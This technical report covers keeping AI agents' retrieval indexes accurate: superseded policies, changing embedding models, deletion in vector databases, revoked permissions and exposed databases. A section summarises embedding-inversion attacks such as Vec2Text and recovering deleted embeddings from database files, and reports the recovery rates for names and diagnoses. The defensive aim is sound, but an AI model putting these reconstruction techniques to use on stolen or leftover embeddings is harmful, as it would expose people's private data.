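Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can work out from dates that a document no longer applies. They used 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old recommendation ended. The model saw the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the recommendation ended and once with it dated after. In two further versions of the test, the prompt also gave the end date, in a sentence in one version and in a small table in the other.

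The score is the share of responses that give the old answer while the document is valid, minus the share that give it after the document is superseded. A model that always switches at the right time scores 100 points, and one that ignores the dates scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
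| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Dates alone helped very little, whereas explicit end dates let the two large models switch almost perfectly. The small models improved much less.

This result differs from StaleBench, where showing the year fixed nearly everything, because the StaleBench readers were given both versions with a year on each and only had to pick the later one. Here the model was given one dated document, and a document's age doesn't show whether anything has replaced it. A ten-year-old refund policy may still be in force, and one from last month may already have ended. Printing dates therefore helps a lot when the search returns both versions, but little when it returns only the old one.

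### Overwriting the old version

Another approach is to remove the old version from the index when the new one arrives. MemStrata extracts a subject, a relation and a value from each statement, such as "customer refunds", "time limit" and "14 days". It then looks for a stored fact with the same subject and relation. If that fact has a different value, MemStrata retires it, so later searches return only the new one. This step doesn't depend on how similar the two embeddings are.

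In Yadav's tests, which used 20 to 30 changed facts each, MemStrata led to 95 to 100% correct answers, compared with 20 to 43% for ordinary semantic search. Part of the gap arose because the model reading the search results often gave no answer when it saw two versions. When Yadav required an answer, ordinary search led to 63 to 85% correct answers, and 15 to 40% of answers gave the outdated value. All the facts were about code and software settings, and the old and new sentences were identical except for the value. On messier prose, the extraction step worked only about 44% of the time. A handbook, with its exceptions and cross-references, is probably closer to the messier prose.

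The hard part is recognizing that two statements are about the same fact. Writers usually give a full name once and a shorter one afterwards, so "Marcelo Ebrard" becomes "Ebrard". Murshed repeated the StaleBench tests with short names in the later statements wherever a suitable one existed. The table shows the share of questions for which the current version came first.

| Method | Full names | Short names in later statements |
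|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, all versions kept | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Embedding search, re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwriting, matched by similarity | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Overwriting, matched by exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overwriting, matched with a list of short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| The same list, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |

Exact matching went from nearly perfect to almost useless when names were shortened. A program that looks for "Marcelo Ebrard" doesn't find the name in a sentence about "Ebrard", so it stores the sentence as a new fact and leaves the old one in place. The old sentence then has an advantage in the search because it contains the full name used in the question. That advantage also affects indexes that never overwrite anything. With short names, plain embedding search put an outdated version first for 87% of questions and BM25 did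 so for 93%, compared with 53% and 59% with full names. The full-name figures may therefore understate the problem in ordinary writing.

The best method used a list of every subject with its short names, and applied it to both the stored statements and the question. Murshed's list was guaranteed to be complete because of how it was built, but a company's list would not be. Employees might write "refund period", "returns window" or "the 30-day rule" for the same policy, and the program has to match all three to that policy.

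Asking a language model to do the matching didn't remove the need for a list of names. Murshed showed GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked which, if any, described the same fact. The current version came first for 84.6% of questions with full names and 45.9% with short names. The right candidate was usually among the four, but the model often failed to pick it. Murshed tried only one prompt and gave the model no list of names, so a better setup might improve the results considerably.

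Products that advertise this kind of updating need testing too. Murshed ran several agent memory systems on 150 of the facts. Mem0 0.1.118 compares new statements with stored ones and updates them, but in version 2.0.11 the standard function for adding a memory only adds entries, so old versions accumulate. Graphiti correctly marks most superseded facts as invalid, but its default search still returns them. The search ranked the current version first for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% when Murshed moved the facts still marked as valid to the top. Tests with only two to six statements revealed both problems, and a developer could repeat them after every software update.

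### When an old statement arrives last

Overwriting treats the last statement to arrive as the current one. This fails if, for example, a company indexes its handbook first and imports its old mail archive a month later. A 2024 email stating an old refund period would then overwrite the current one.

Murshed simulated this by making the newest version of some facts arrive before the version it replaced. When this happened to a quarter of the facts, the score for overwriting by exact name fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. The errors are hard to notice because the index no longer holds a version that contradicts the wrong one. Overwriting only when the incoming statement has a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but this again relies on correct dates.

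In a more extreme test in *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav stored the old and new versions of 130 software facts, then added every old statement again, as if an agent had reopened the old files. The share of correct answers fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. A rule that a retired value can never become current again raised the share to 97.7%.

But that rule would be wrong if the company later went back to 30 days. The index would receive 30, then 14, then 30, just as it would if somebody forwarded the old email. Yadav points out that no fixed rule based only on the values and their order can be right in both cases, since it must give the same answer to the same input. A better similarity measure or a more capable model doesn't supply the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

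The program needs the source of each statement and a list of the sources that can change the policy. A company could decide that only an edit to the handbook changes the refund period, and treat emails and minutes as records of what people said. The program could then accept a handbook edit that restores the 30-day period and ignore the forwarded email.

### Storing when each fact is valid

Overwriting also loses information that the agent may need. A customer who bought a product in May, before the refund period changed in June, may still be entitled to the old 30-day period. If the program wrongly treats two different policies as versions of the same policy, deleting the older text removes a rule that is still in force.

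The alternative is to keep both versions and store each one's validity interval, the dates between which it applies. The 30-day entry might run from 1 March 2024 to 31 May 2026, and the 14-day entry from 1 June 2026 with no end date. Before ranking, the search filters out entries that were not valid on the date the question is about. In StaleBench, marking old versions as invalid was as accurate as deleting them when the program matched facts well, though the index held about twice as many entries.

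NuggetIndex tries to work out these intervals automatically. A language model extracts facts from documents, and the system looks for phrases such as "since 2019" to set the start and end dates. If it finds no start date, it uses the document's date, and if it finds no end date, it leaves the interval open. When a later revision of a document drops a statement, the system ends that statement's interval. It also labels each fact as active, deprecated (superseded) or contested. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of answers appropriate to the question's date rose by 9 percentage points, and that conflicts in the retrieved evidence fell by 55%.

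Some of its rules suit public sources better than company documents. A newer value replaces an older one only if at least two independent sources support it. If the corrected handbook page is the only document that gives the refund period as 14 days, the published algorithm marks both the old and new periods as contested, even though the handbook alone should be enough. The system also treats every edit as a change in the facts, so correcting a typo in the refund period would record the typo as a past policy.

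A validity interval is different from a preference for recent text, and combining the two can penalize old entries that are still valid. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) ranks entries by a weighted sum of similarity, time, confidence and links to other entries. On an invented collection of policies with several versions, this reduced the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. But a valid entry's time score halves every 30 days, while an expired entry's is always 0.05, so after about 130 days a valid policy scores lower on time than an expired one. Excluding expired entries and leaving age out of the ranking would be safer for a handbook, where a rule may stay in force for years.

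For questions about the current policy, the model should usually receive only the valid entry. Yadav compared this with a context that said the value "was A; is now B". Accuracy was 95.4% with the current value alone and 84.6% with the history included. Yadav used a 7-billion-parameter model. The drop in accuracy may be smaller for a stronger model, since the larger models in Ahmed and colleagues' study handled explicit end dates far better than the small ones. Questions about the past still need the old entries, so the agent should be able to request them separately.

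The employee who shortens the refund period knows when the old one ends, so the best time to record that date is when they save the new page. A program can then add the date to the index entries for the 2024 email and the meeting minutes without changing the documents. The program still has to find every entry that mentions the old period, whatever the writer called it, but for a policy this important an employee could check the list by hand.

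## Changing the embedding model

Companies change embedding models because newer ones find more of the right passages or handle new kinds of material. For example, *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1* (Modi, 2026) presents a Microsoft model that also finds answers in charts, tables and scanned pages. Sometimes companies have to change because the provider withdraws the old model. In both cases, every embedding in the index becomes obsolete at once, even if nobody has edited a document.

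### Why embeddings from two models can't be compared

An embedding model is trained to give similar texts embeddings that point in similar directions, but training doesn't determine which direction represents which subject. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so two models can be equally good and still give the same text different embeddings.

In the earlier two-number example, the first number stood for refunds and the second for delivery. Suppose a new model puts them in the opposite order. It embeds the question about returning a product as (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), while the index still holds the old model's embeddings.

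| Text | Embedding in the index | Cosine with the old model's question | Cosine with the new model's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund page, 30 days | (4, 1) | 0.997 | 0.537 |
| Refund page, 14 days | (4, 2) | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| Courier collection times | (1, 4) | 0.537 | 0.997 |

The search now puts the courier page first. If the new model had embedded the pages too, all the scores would be the same as before. Real models, and even versions of one model, differ in more complicated ways. Google's developer guide *Embeddings* describes the embeddings of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 as incompatible and tells developers who upgrade to re-embed all their data.

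Mixing embeddings from the two models may not cause an error message. A database normally rejects an embedding of the wrong length, but both Google models produce 3,072 numbers by default. If a developer changes the model's name in the settings and the indexing program re-embeds only edited text, the index will gradually come to hold embeddings from both models. Whichever model embeds the question, the scores for part of the collection are then meaningless. The program therefore has to compare model names as well as text hashes.

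An embedding model can get a new name without its embeddings changing. When Google replaced an experimental model with gemini-embedding-001, Choi (2025) told users of the experimental model in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* that they didn't need to re-embed anything. A developer can check whether the embeddings have changed by embedding a few stored chunks again and comparing the results with the stored embeddings.

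### Rebuilding the index or running two

The simplest way to upgrade is to build a second index with the new model while the old one keeps working, test it, switch over and delete the old one. Search is never worse than before, but until the switch the company has to store both indexes and make every edit in both. If an employee corrects the refund page during the rebuild and the program updates only the old index, the switch brings back the 30-day period.

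Re-embedding the handbook's 15,000 chunks of 800 tokens, or 12 million tokens in total, would cost about $1.80 at the price Choi lists. Large collections are harder to re-embed. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the team that tested code changes, put the time for hundreds of millions of documents at days on AI chips.

A company can also search both indexes during the transition. The program embeds each question with both models, searches each index with the matching embedding and merges the two lists by rank. This allows a gradual move, perhaps one department at a time. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that searching both indexes doubles the computing resources needed to answer queries. If the company never finishes the move, it has to keep maintaining both models and both indexes.

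### Translating new questions for the old index

Vejendla's own method keeps the old index. The new model embeds each question, and a small function called an adapter converts the result into an approximation of the old model's embedding. The search then runs on the old index as usual.

To fit the adapter, Vejendla took 20,000 documents from a collection of one million and embedded them with both models. The adapter g is the function that minimizes the average squared distance between the converted embeddings and the old ones:

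average of |g(new embedding) − old embedding|²

In the two-number example, g would swap the numbers, turning (1, 3) back into (3, 1). Vejendla tested a rotation, a slightly more flexible linear function and a small neural network. For an upgrade from the model MiniLM to MPNet, the rotation achieved 95 to 97% of the recall of full re-embedding on three text collections, and the neural network 98 to 99%. The conversion added less than 10 microseconds per question. When the old model was GloVe, a much simpler method based on averaging word embeddings, the best of the three achieved only 71.5%.

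Vejendla also reports that an adapter needs less than a hundredth of the compute that a rebuild does, but the paper's estimates are inconsistent. In one comparison, a rebuild for a million items takes about 100 GPU-hours. Elsewhere, re-embedding a million items takes 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour.

### Whether an adapter beats the old model

Those percentages measure how close an adapter comes to the new model. But Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter is worth installing only if it beats the old model, which the company could keep using.

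The main example is an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, tested on a million web passages with real search questions. Recall@10, the share of the passages judged relevant to a question that appear in the top ten results, rose from 0.8335 with the old model to 0.8805 with the new one. Most questions have only one passage marked as relevant, so the search found it for about 83 questions in 100 before the upgrade and 88 after. To match the old model, an adapter needs 94.7% of the new model's recall (0.8335 / 0.8805). The best of the five kinds tested reached 64%, or about 56 questions in 100, so a company that installed it would lose far more recall than the upgrade could gain.

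Zhao and colleagues tried adapters on 15 pairs of models. Adapters beat the old model for only one pair, a small and a large version of Qwen3-Embedding. The best margin was 0.0044, below the 0.005 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest difference worth counting.

This is less surprising because an adapter is fitted to reproduce the old model's embeddings of questions. If it did so perfectly, the search would return exactly the old results. An adapter can improve on those results only if its output keeps some of the new model's more accurate representation of the question.

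### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Zhao and colleagues also found adapters that reached at least 95% of the new model's recall on three of their 15 pairs, but in two of those three, the old model was still better. Vejendla doesn't report how well the old model does with its own question embeddings, so we can't tell whether the adapters in that study were worth using.

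The baseline doesn't explain why one study's best adapter reached 99% and the other's 64%. The tests differ in at least three ways:

- Vejendla's "questions" were documents of the same kind as those in the index, such as news articles used to find similar news articles. Zhao and colleagues used short search questions. Adapters fitted on documents may convert questions less well, but Zhao and colleagues also fitted some on questions and reported the best result.
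- MiniLM and MPNet come from the same software library and may be more alike than MiniLM and bge-base. Vejendla says that adapters work best between closely related models.
- Vejendla counted a result as correct if it was among the new model's own ten nearest neighbours, whether or not it was relevant. Zhao and colleagues used people's judgments of relevance.

The last difference makes Vejendla's results harder to explain, because matching another model's whole top ten is hard. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, 21.5% of the new model's top ten didn't appear in the old model's top 50. An adapter that copied the old model perfectly would therefore score below 79% by Vejendla's measure. For such an adapter to reach 99% with MiniLM and MPNet, the two models would have to rank almost exactly the same documents as closest.

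Searching the old index with unconverted embeddings from the new model should find almost none of the right neighbours among a million items. But Vejendla also reports 59 to 72% of full recall for MiniLM and MPNet in this test, and 21.3% for GloVe, whose embeddings had been stretched to the right length by a random function. The paper doesn't explain these results. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the test with Vejendla's models and collections, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain. Until somebody repeats it, a company should assume that an adapter will make search worse, and test it against the old model before using it.

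### Re-scoring the old index's results

The old index can be more useful for finding candidate passages. In what Zhao and colleagues call window re-ranking, the old model embeds the question and the old index returns its top 50 passages. The new model then embeds the question and any of the 50 passages it hasn't embedded before, and re-ranks all 50. The system saves the new embeddings for later questions, while a background program embeds the rest of the collection with the new model.

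This works because the old model usually ranks the right passage in its top 50, even when the passage isn't in the top ten. The table gives the results for the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base.

| Method during the upgrade | Recall@10 | Needs the old model for questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old index until the rebuild finishes | 0.834 | Yes |
| Old index with the best adapter | 0.56 | No |
| Re-scoring 50 candidates | 0.878 | Yes |
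| New index, once complete | 0.881 | No |

Re-scoring gives almost all the benefit of the new model immediately, but some questions take longer to answer. On one graphics card, embedding 50 passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds, and waiting for a background batch to finish could add as much as 665 milliseconds.

It also embeds more passages early. By the time the system had answered the test questions, it had embedded 26.4% of the passages, compared with 3% for an ordinary rebuild. Every method eventually embeds the same number of passages, because the company can't delete the old index until every passage has a new embedding. Zhao and colleagues point out that this follows from the requirement to finish the rebuild, so no experiment is needed to show it. Vejendla likewise lists as a limitation that adapters only postpone re-embedding.

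How much work re-scoring postpones depends mainly on the size of the collection. If m questions each bring up K candidates from N passages, the expected share that needs embedding is at most:

1 − (1 − K/N)^m

For the 6,980 questions in the test, the limit is 29.5%. The measured share was lower because some passages came up for many questions. With 8.8 million passages and the same questions, the measured share was 3.8%, so re-scoring could be useful for a large mail archive. For the handbook's 15,000 chunks, the limit is 63% after 300 questions and 96% after 1,000, so re-scoring would postpone little work, and an ordinary rebuild is simpler.

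Some upgrades aren't worth making. Replacing bge-base with e5-base lowered recall by 0.0009. The benefit also depends on the collection. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged the collection from one million passages to 8.8 million, the gain from replacing MiniLM with bge-small grew from 0.032 to 0.055, while the gain from replacing bge-small with bge-base shrank from 0.015 to 0.010. A company should therefore compare the models on its own documents and questions before upgrading.

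### When a provider withdraws the model

A company that runs its own copy of an embedding model can put off an upgrade for as long as it likes. A company that uses a hosted model has to switch before the provider shuts that model down. After the shutdown, the index still holds every chunk and embedding, but the company can no longer embed questions to compare with them or add new documents. Semantic search then stops working for the whole collection.

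In July 2025, Choi announced that Google would close embedding-001 on 14 August 2025 and text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026. In February 2026, a developer wrote in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026) that calls to both models had worked until a few days earlier but now failed. In reply, someone confirmed that Google had retired both models, and recommended gemini-embedding-001. Another user complained about having to recompute all embeddings whenever a model is retired.

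The deadline wasn't clear to everyone. In another thread, *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a developer had received an email with an October 2025 deadline, while one Google page listed no retirement date and another gave January 2026. But Google Cloud lists the model as available until 1 April 2027 on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, so some developers may have been able to keep their indexes by switching services.

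Once the old model is withdrawn, a company can't keep using it, which changes the case for an adapter. Ordinary re-scoring also stops working, because it uses the old model to find candidates. Vejendla's claim that an adapter can't be fitted once the old model is unavailable seems too strict, because the index already contains old embeddings of the documents. A company that has kept the documents' text needs only the new model to make the pairs. Either the adapter or BM25 could serve until the rebuild finishes. For a collection as small as the handbook, a rebuild may be quick enough to make both unnecessary.

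OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. When it withdrew its first embedding models in January 2024, it offered to pay for re-embedding. In 2026, it mistakenly told developers that it would retire text-embedding-3-small, then corrected the email. Before the correction, a developer in the thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* (2026) asked OpenAI to release the model for download, because switching to another would mean re-embedding an entire history. A company that chooses a downloadable model from the start avoids the risk of a provider retiring it, but has to run the model itself.

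## Deleted documents, revoked permissions and what stored vectors reveal

Suppose a customer mentions an illness in an email about a late refund, then later asks the company to erase the email. An employee deletes it from the mailbox, but the vector index keeps its copy until a program detects the deletion and sends the database a delete command. The effect of that command depends on the database.

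| State of the entry | Can appear in results | Searches pass through it | Embedding on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removed from the search graph | No | No | Possibly |
| Erased from storage | No | No | Only in backups |

Hiding the entry is enough if the company only wants its agent to stop quoting an old policy, but a request to erase personal data requires deleting the data from storage and backups.

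### Tombstones

Removing a point from an HNSW graph can cut off the route to other points. According to *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (Mishra, Naamad and colleagues, 2025), the usual solution is to mark the deleted entry with a tombstone and rebuild the whole index from time to time. A tombstone keeps an entry out of the results but leaves its embedding and links in place. Searches can still follow those links to live entries, but they also spend time on entries they can't return, and the database frees no memory.

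Mishra and colleagues compared ways of deleting entries on four collections of a million embeddings each. They deleted 80% of the entries in small batches and ran the same queries after each batch. Tombstones gave the best recall, slightly better even than rebuilding, but needed 2.5 to 3 times as many comparisons per query as the researchers' own method, which removes the entry and links some of its former neighbours to each other. We can't calculate exactly how much time a rebuild would save from this ratio, because it doesn't compare tombstones with a fresh index. Removing entries without adding any links kept searches fast, but recall fell the most.

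A few tombstones slow search only slightly. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 50 entries from an index of 1,000. The average search took 34.8 microseconds with the deleted entries still in the graph and 33.3 microseconds without them.

Edits create tombstones too, because the old entries are deleted. If each of the handbook's 10,000 pages changes every 30 days and each edit replaces two chunks, the index gains about 670 tombstones a day. After about three months without a rebuild, tombstones would outnumber the 15,000 live entries four to one and reach the 80% level in the experiment.

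### Live entries that no search can reach

Some software saves space by replacing deleted entries with new ones. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) found that this can make other entries impossible to find.

A link in the graph may run in only one direction, because the program removes links from any point that has too many. Suppose the only link to the courier page comes from an entry that the company deletes. When the program reuses that entry's place, it chooses new links for the entry's neighbours. If none of those links leads to the courier page, no search can reach the page, even though it is still valid and its text is still in the database.

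Xiao and colleagues repeatedly deleted a random 5% of a collection and reinserted the same entries. After 3,000 rounds, 3 to 4% of the entries were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Letting each search examine more candidates didn't help, because no links led to the unreachable entries.

Each entry was replaced about 150 times on average. A handbook whose pages change every 30 days would take 12 years to reach that number, while agent memory that a program rewrites every hour would take less than a week. An unreachable entry is also hard to notice.

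To find the missing entries, Xiao and colleagues request as many results as the index has entries and check which entries don't appear. They put those in a second, smaller index and search both. *SHINE* (2025) notes that the common remedy is to rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions. For a collection as small as the handbook, comparing the question with every live embedding avoids both problems, since it requires no graph.

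Removing entries properly is slow because each point stores only its outgoing links, so the program has to search for the points that link to a deleted entry. In tests in *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three existing methods took between 2 and 14 times as long to delete an entry as to insert one. After half of a collection had been deleted, recall had fallen from 99.6% to 98.8% with one existing method but risen slightly with another, so deletion doesn't have to damage the graph. Wu and colleagues' own method takes nearly the same time to delete an entry as to insert one.

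### Reconstructing text from embeddings

Someone who steals a list of embeddings may be able to reconstruct the texts they came from. This is called embedding inversion, and it works well on short texts.

The best-known method, Vec2Text (2023), uses two trained language models. The first turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker embeds that guess with the same embedding model the company used, and the second model revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. The attacker repeats the embedding and revision until the guess stops improving. In its best reported setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

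In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text to attack two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
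|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests typed to a chatbot, not patient records. Many may share stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embedding, so we can't tell how much of the recovered text came from the embedding rather than the language model's knowledge of common phrases. They also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which matter most for privacy.

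An 800-token chunk is roughly 50 times as long as these texts, but its embedding is the same length, so an attacker is much less likely to recover a whole chunk exactly. A more thorough search might do better, though, because the attack made at most five revisions and followed only one guess at a time. Training the attack against OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five graphics cards, and an attacker could then use it on any index built with that model.

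Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker must still be able to query the company's embedding model, however. Every attack the paper compares needs either access to that model or a set of leaked pairs.

An attacker who copies the whole database often doesn't need inversion to recover the text, because most indexes store each chunk's text next to its embedding. Inversion matters if the company keeps the text somewhere else, or has deleted the text but not the embedding.

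### Recovering deleted entries from disk

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested whether embeddings survive deletion. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 of them with its standard command. Queries no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged by reading the index file directly.

The evidence for other databases is weaker. The HNSW index tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so applications that use it have to hide deleted entries themselves. In a third database, Weaviate, disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after a deletion, but the researchers didn't extract any embeddings. Some databases also remove hidden entries later in the background, so embeddings may survive only for a time.

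The attacker needs access to the raw files, for example as a dishonest administrator or through badly configured cloud storage or a stolen backup. Being able to send queries isn't enough.

The researchers then ran Vec2Text on deleted embeddings from several kinds of text.

| Deleted text | Records | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 25.5% of person names, 46.4% of places, 6.2% of organizations |
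| Invented patient records | 1,000 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, 3.4% of drugs, no dates of birth |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | Almost nothing |

The researchers also scored the reconstructions by ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words two texts share in the same order. The 500 Wikipedia extracts scored 0.207 and the intensive-care notes about 0.005. The 0.207 overstates how much the attack recovered, because any two pieces of English share some common words. The attack still scored about 0.073 when the researchers added so much noise that the embeddings were unrelated to the originals.

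Training the attack on medical text raised the score for intensive-care notes to 0.077, no better than this background level. A more thorough search then raised it to 0.232, but only on "the retained records", and the paper doesn't report how many there were. The biographies are probably an easy case, because the attack was trained on similar text. Company email would probably score somewhere between the biographies and the notes, but the study didn't test it. Still, recovering even one name in ten from deleted customer emails would be a serious leak.

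Chakraborttii and colleagues also conclude that the attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the company used, because three other models rated the reconstructed texts as similar to the originals. Those ratings show that the texts are similar, but not that the attack works on embeddings from other models. When the researchers tried the attack on OpenAI embeddings without retraining it, the score was 0.020.

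Reading leftover data from the disk may be an easier way to recover a deleted email than the attack. ChromaDB keeps its records in a SQLite database, and the paper warns that SQLite's ordinary delete command leaves old data readable on disk until something overwrites it. The warning concerns encryption keys, but the text of a deleted chunk could survive in the same way.

### Protecting embeddings and erasing them

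One proposed defence is to add random noise to every embedding. In the *Ghost Vectors* tests, the smallest amount of noise largely stopped the attack, cutting the reconstruction score from 0.207 to 0.083, close to the background level. But it reduced recall to 55.8%, which would make the index nearly useless.

A company can instead apply the same secret rotation to all its embeddings, which leaves their cosine similarities unchanged. The score then fell to 0.073, but returned to 0.215 once the researchers reversed the rotation. The server needs the secret rotation to process queries, so an attacker who can read the server's files may find it. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defence, multiplying the embeddings by a secret number. If that number is the same for the whole embedding, it changes only the embedding's length, so an attacker can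 undo it by scaling every embedding to length 1.

For deleted entries, Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 entries, and the attack then recovered nothing. Rebuilding the index without those entries took 2.25 seconds. According to the researchers, neither method protects against an attacker who copied the files beforehand. Encryption leaves the entries in the graph, which lowered recall to 90.4% in their test. For a small index, rebuilding is simpler and also removes the tombstones. With either method, the company also has to delete old backups or let them expire.

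The law is a reason to do this promptly. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have personal data erased "without undue delay", with exceptions such as records a company must keep by law. If an attacker can reconstruct a customer's name from an embedding, the embedding is probably personal data too.

Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that hiding an entry may therefore breach the GDPR. That is plausible when the embedding stays on disk indefinitely. They also cite European guidelines as requiring verifiable, irreversible erasure, but those guidelines are about removing results from internet search engines. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to tell a person what it has done about their erasure request. A company that rebuilds its index weekly can erase the entry from the live system well within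 that time, but one that never rebuilds may keep it for years.

### Whether a deleted record still affects searches

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with *Ghost Vectors*, argues more broadly that a deleted record goes on influencing search results even when the database never returns it. The paper calls this a failure of "semantic erasure". By its definition, erasure succeeds if searches give the same results as if the record had never been in the index.

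They indexed 500 invented records about people and chose 18 to delete. For each one, they found a query that ranked it first, deleted the record and ran the query again. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results from each run and measured the distance between the two averages. They repeated this with three versions of the index, for a total of 54 trials.

The median distance was 0.152, compared with 0.041 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. The first distance was larger in 53 of the 54 trials.

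But deleting the top result has to change the top five, because another record replaces it. If only one record changes, the average moves by a fifth of the distance between the old record and its replacement. A movement of 0.152 therefore means the two were 0.76 apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.71. That is ordinary for two records on the same subject, so the replacement alone can explain the result, without any lasting trace of the deleted record.

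The study's rebuild test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers built a new index from the remaining records, the distance was again 0.152. The new index never contained the deleted record, so it is very close to the comparison that their definition requires. If ordinary deletion and a fresh index give the same result, the deletion worked by that definition. The researchers instead present the result as evidence that even a rebuild can't remove the record's influence.

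Two other results are harder to explain. In an exact search, deleting a record from outside the top five shouldn't change the top five, yet the distance was 0.041. This could be a real effect of the graph, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. The researchers also report that restoring the links that existed before the record was inserted cut the distance from 0.152 to 0.0012. If the deleted record was still absent from the results, its replacement would have to be almost identical to it, and the paper doesn't explain how restoring links could produce such a close match.

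The risk to privacy is small because the attacker has to run the query before the deletion, when the search still returns the record. Comparing those results with results from after the deletion could confirm that somebody deleted the record, but reveals nothing about its contents that the attacker couldn't already read.

In the study, after a patient's record was deleted, a small language model sometimes answered questions about that patient using text from other patients' records. The same could happen with a patient who was never in the index. An agent should therefore check that a retrieved record is about the right person before using it.

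### Permissions that change after indexing

An index can also reveal existing documents to people who have lost permission to read them. Suppose an employee moves from human resources to sales and loses access to salary files. If the indexing program copied each file's list of permitted readers into the index, the employee can still get salary details from the agent until the program updates those lists. Comparing hashes of the text won't detect the change, because the text stays the same when permissions change.

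Storing group names in the index shortens this delay. If a chunk is labeled "human resources", the search tool can look up the group's current members for each question, and an employee loses access as soon as the company removes them from the group. This doesn't help when a file's permissions change, for example when a manager restricts a report that all staff could previously read. To catch that, the tool has to check the original file system to see whether the employee may open each document before passing the text to the model.

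When the tool applies the permissions also matters. Suppose a search returns 20 chunks and the employee may read a tenth of the collection. If the tool removes forbidden chunks after the search, about two will remain on average, assuming permitted and forbidden documents are equally relevant. There may be none left, even if the collection contains a permitted document that answers the question. Filtering before ranking gives the employee the best 20 chunks they are allowed to read.

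Filtering first is harder in an HNSW graph, because the route to a permitted chunk may pass through forbidden ones. The search can treat forbidden chunks like tombstones, passing through them without returning them, but this becomes slow if the employee is allowed to read only a small part of the collection. Comparing the question with every permitted chunk may then be faster. A sensible combination is to filter by the stored labels first, then check the 20 results against the current permissions. The second check removes chunks the employee has lost access to, but chunks the employee has just gained access to won't appear until their labels are updated.

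Both checks have to happen before the text reaches the model. Once the model has received salary data, it may repeat it even if told not to, so such an instruction can't replace access control. A summary can also reveal salaries. If a program summarizes a public page and a salary file together, only people who may read both should be able to retrieve the summary.

Searching the files directly avoids outdated permissions only if the agent uses the employee's own account. Many agents could instead run under a single account that can read everything, and then grep would find the salary files for anyone who asked.

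### Exposed databases

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes these problems under "vector and embedding weaknesses", eighth on its 2025 list for applications that use language models. *LLM08* (2025), a guide to the entry by the security company FireTail, gives unauthorized access and leaks between contexts as examples. Data could leak between contexts if several customers share an index and a developer forgets to filter by customer. Giving each customer a separate index makes such a leak less likely.

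The category is ninth on the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection, which includes stealing data through instructions planted in a document, is first, and disclosure of sensitive information is second.

Known exposures have had simpler causes than embedding inversion. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found a vector database containing a company's support tickets. Customers had included passwords and other login details so that support staff could investigate problems. The details were stored as plain text and still worked, giving access to the customers' accounts on other services. Deleting the tickets wouldn't have been enough, because anyone who had copied the login details could use them until the customers changed them.

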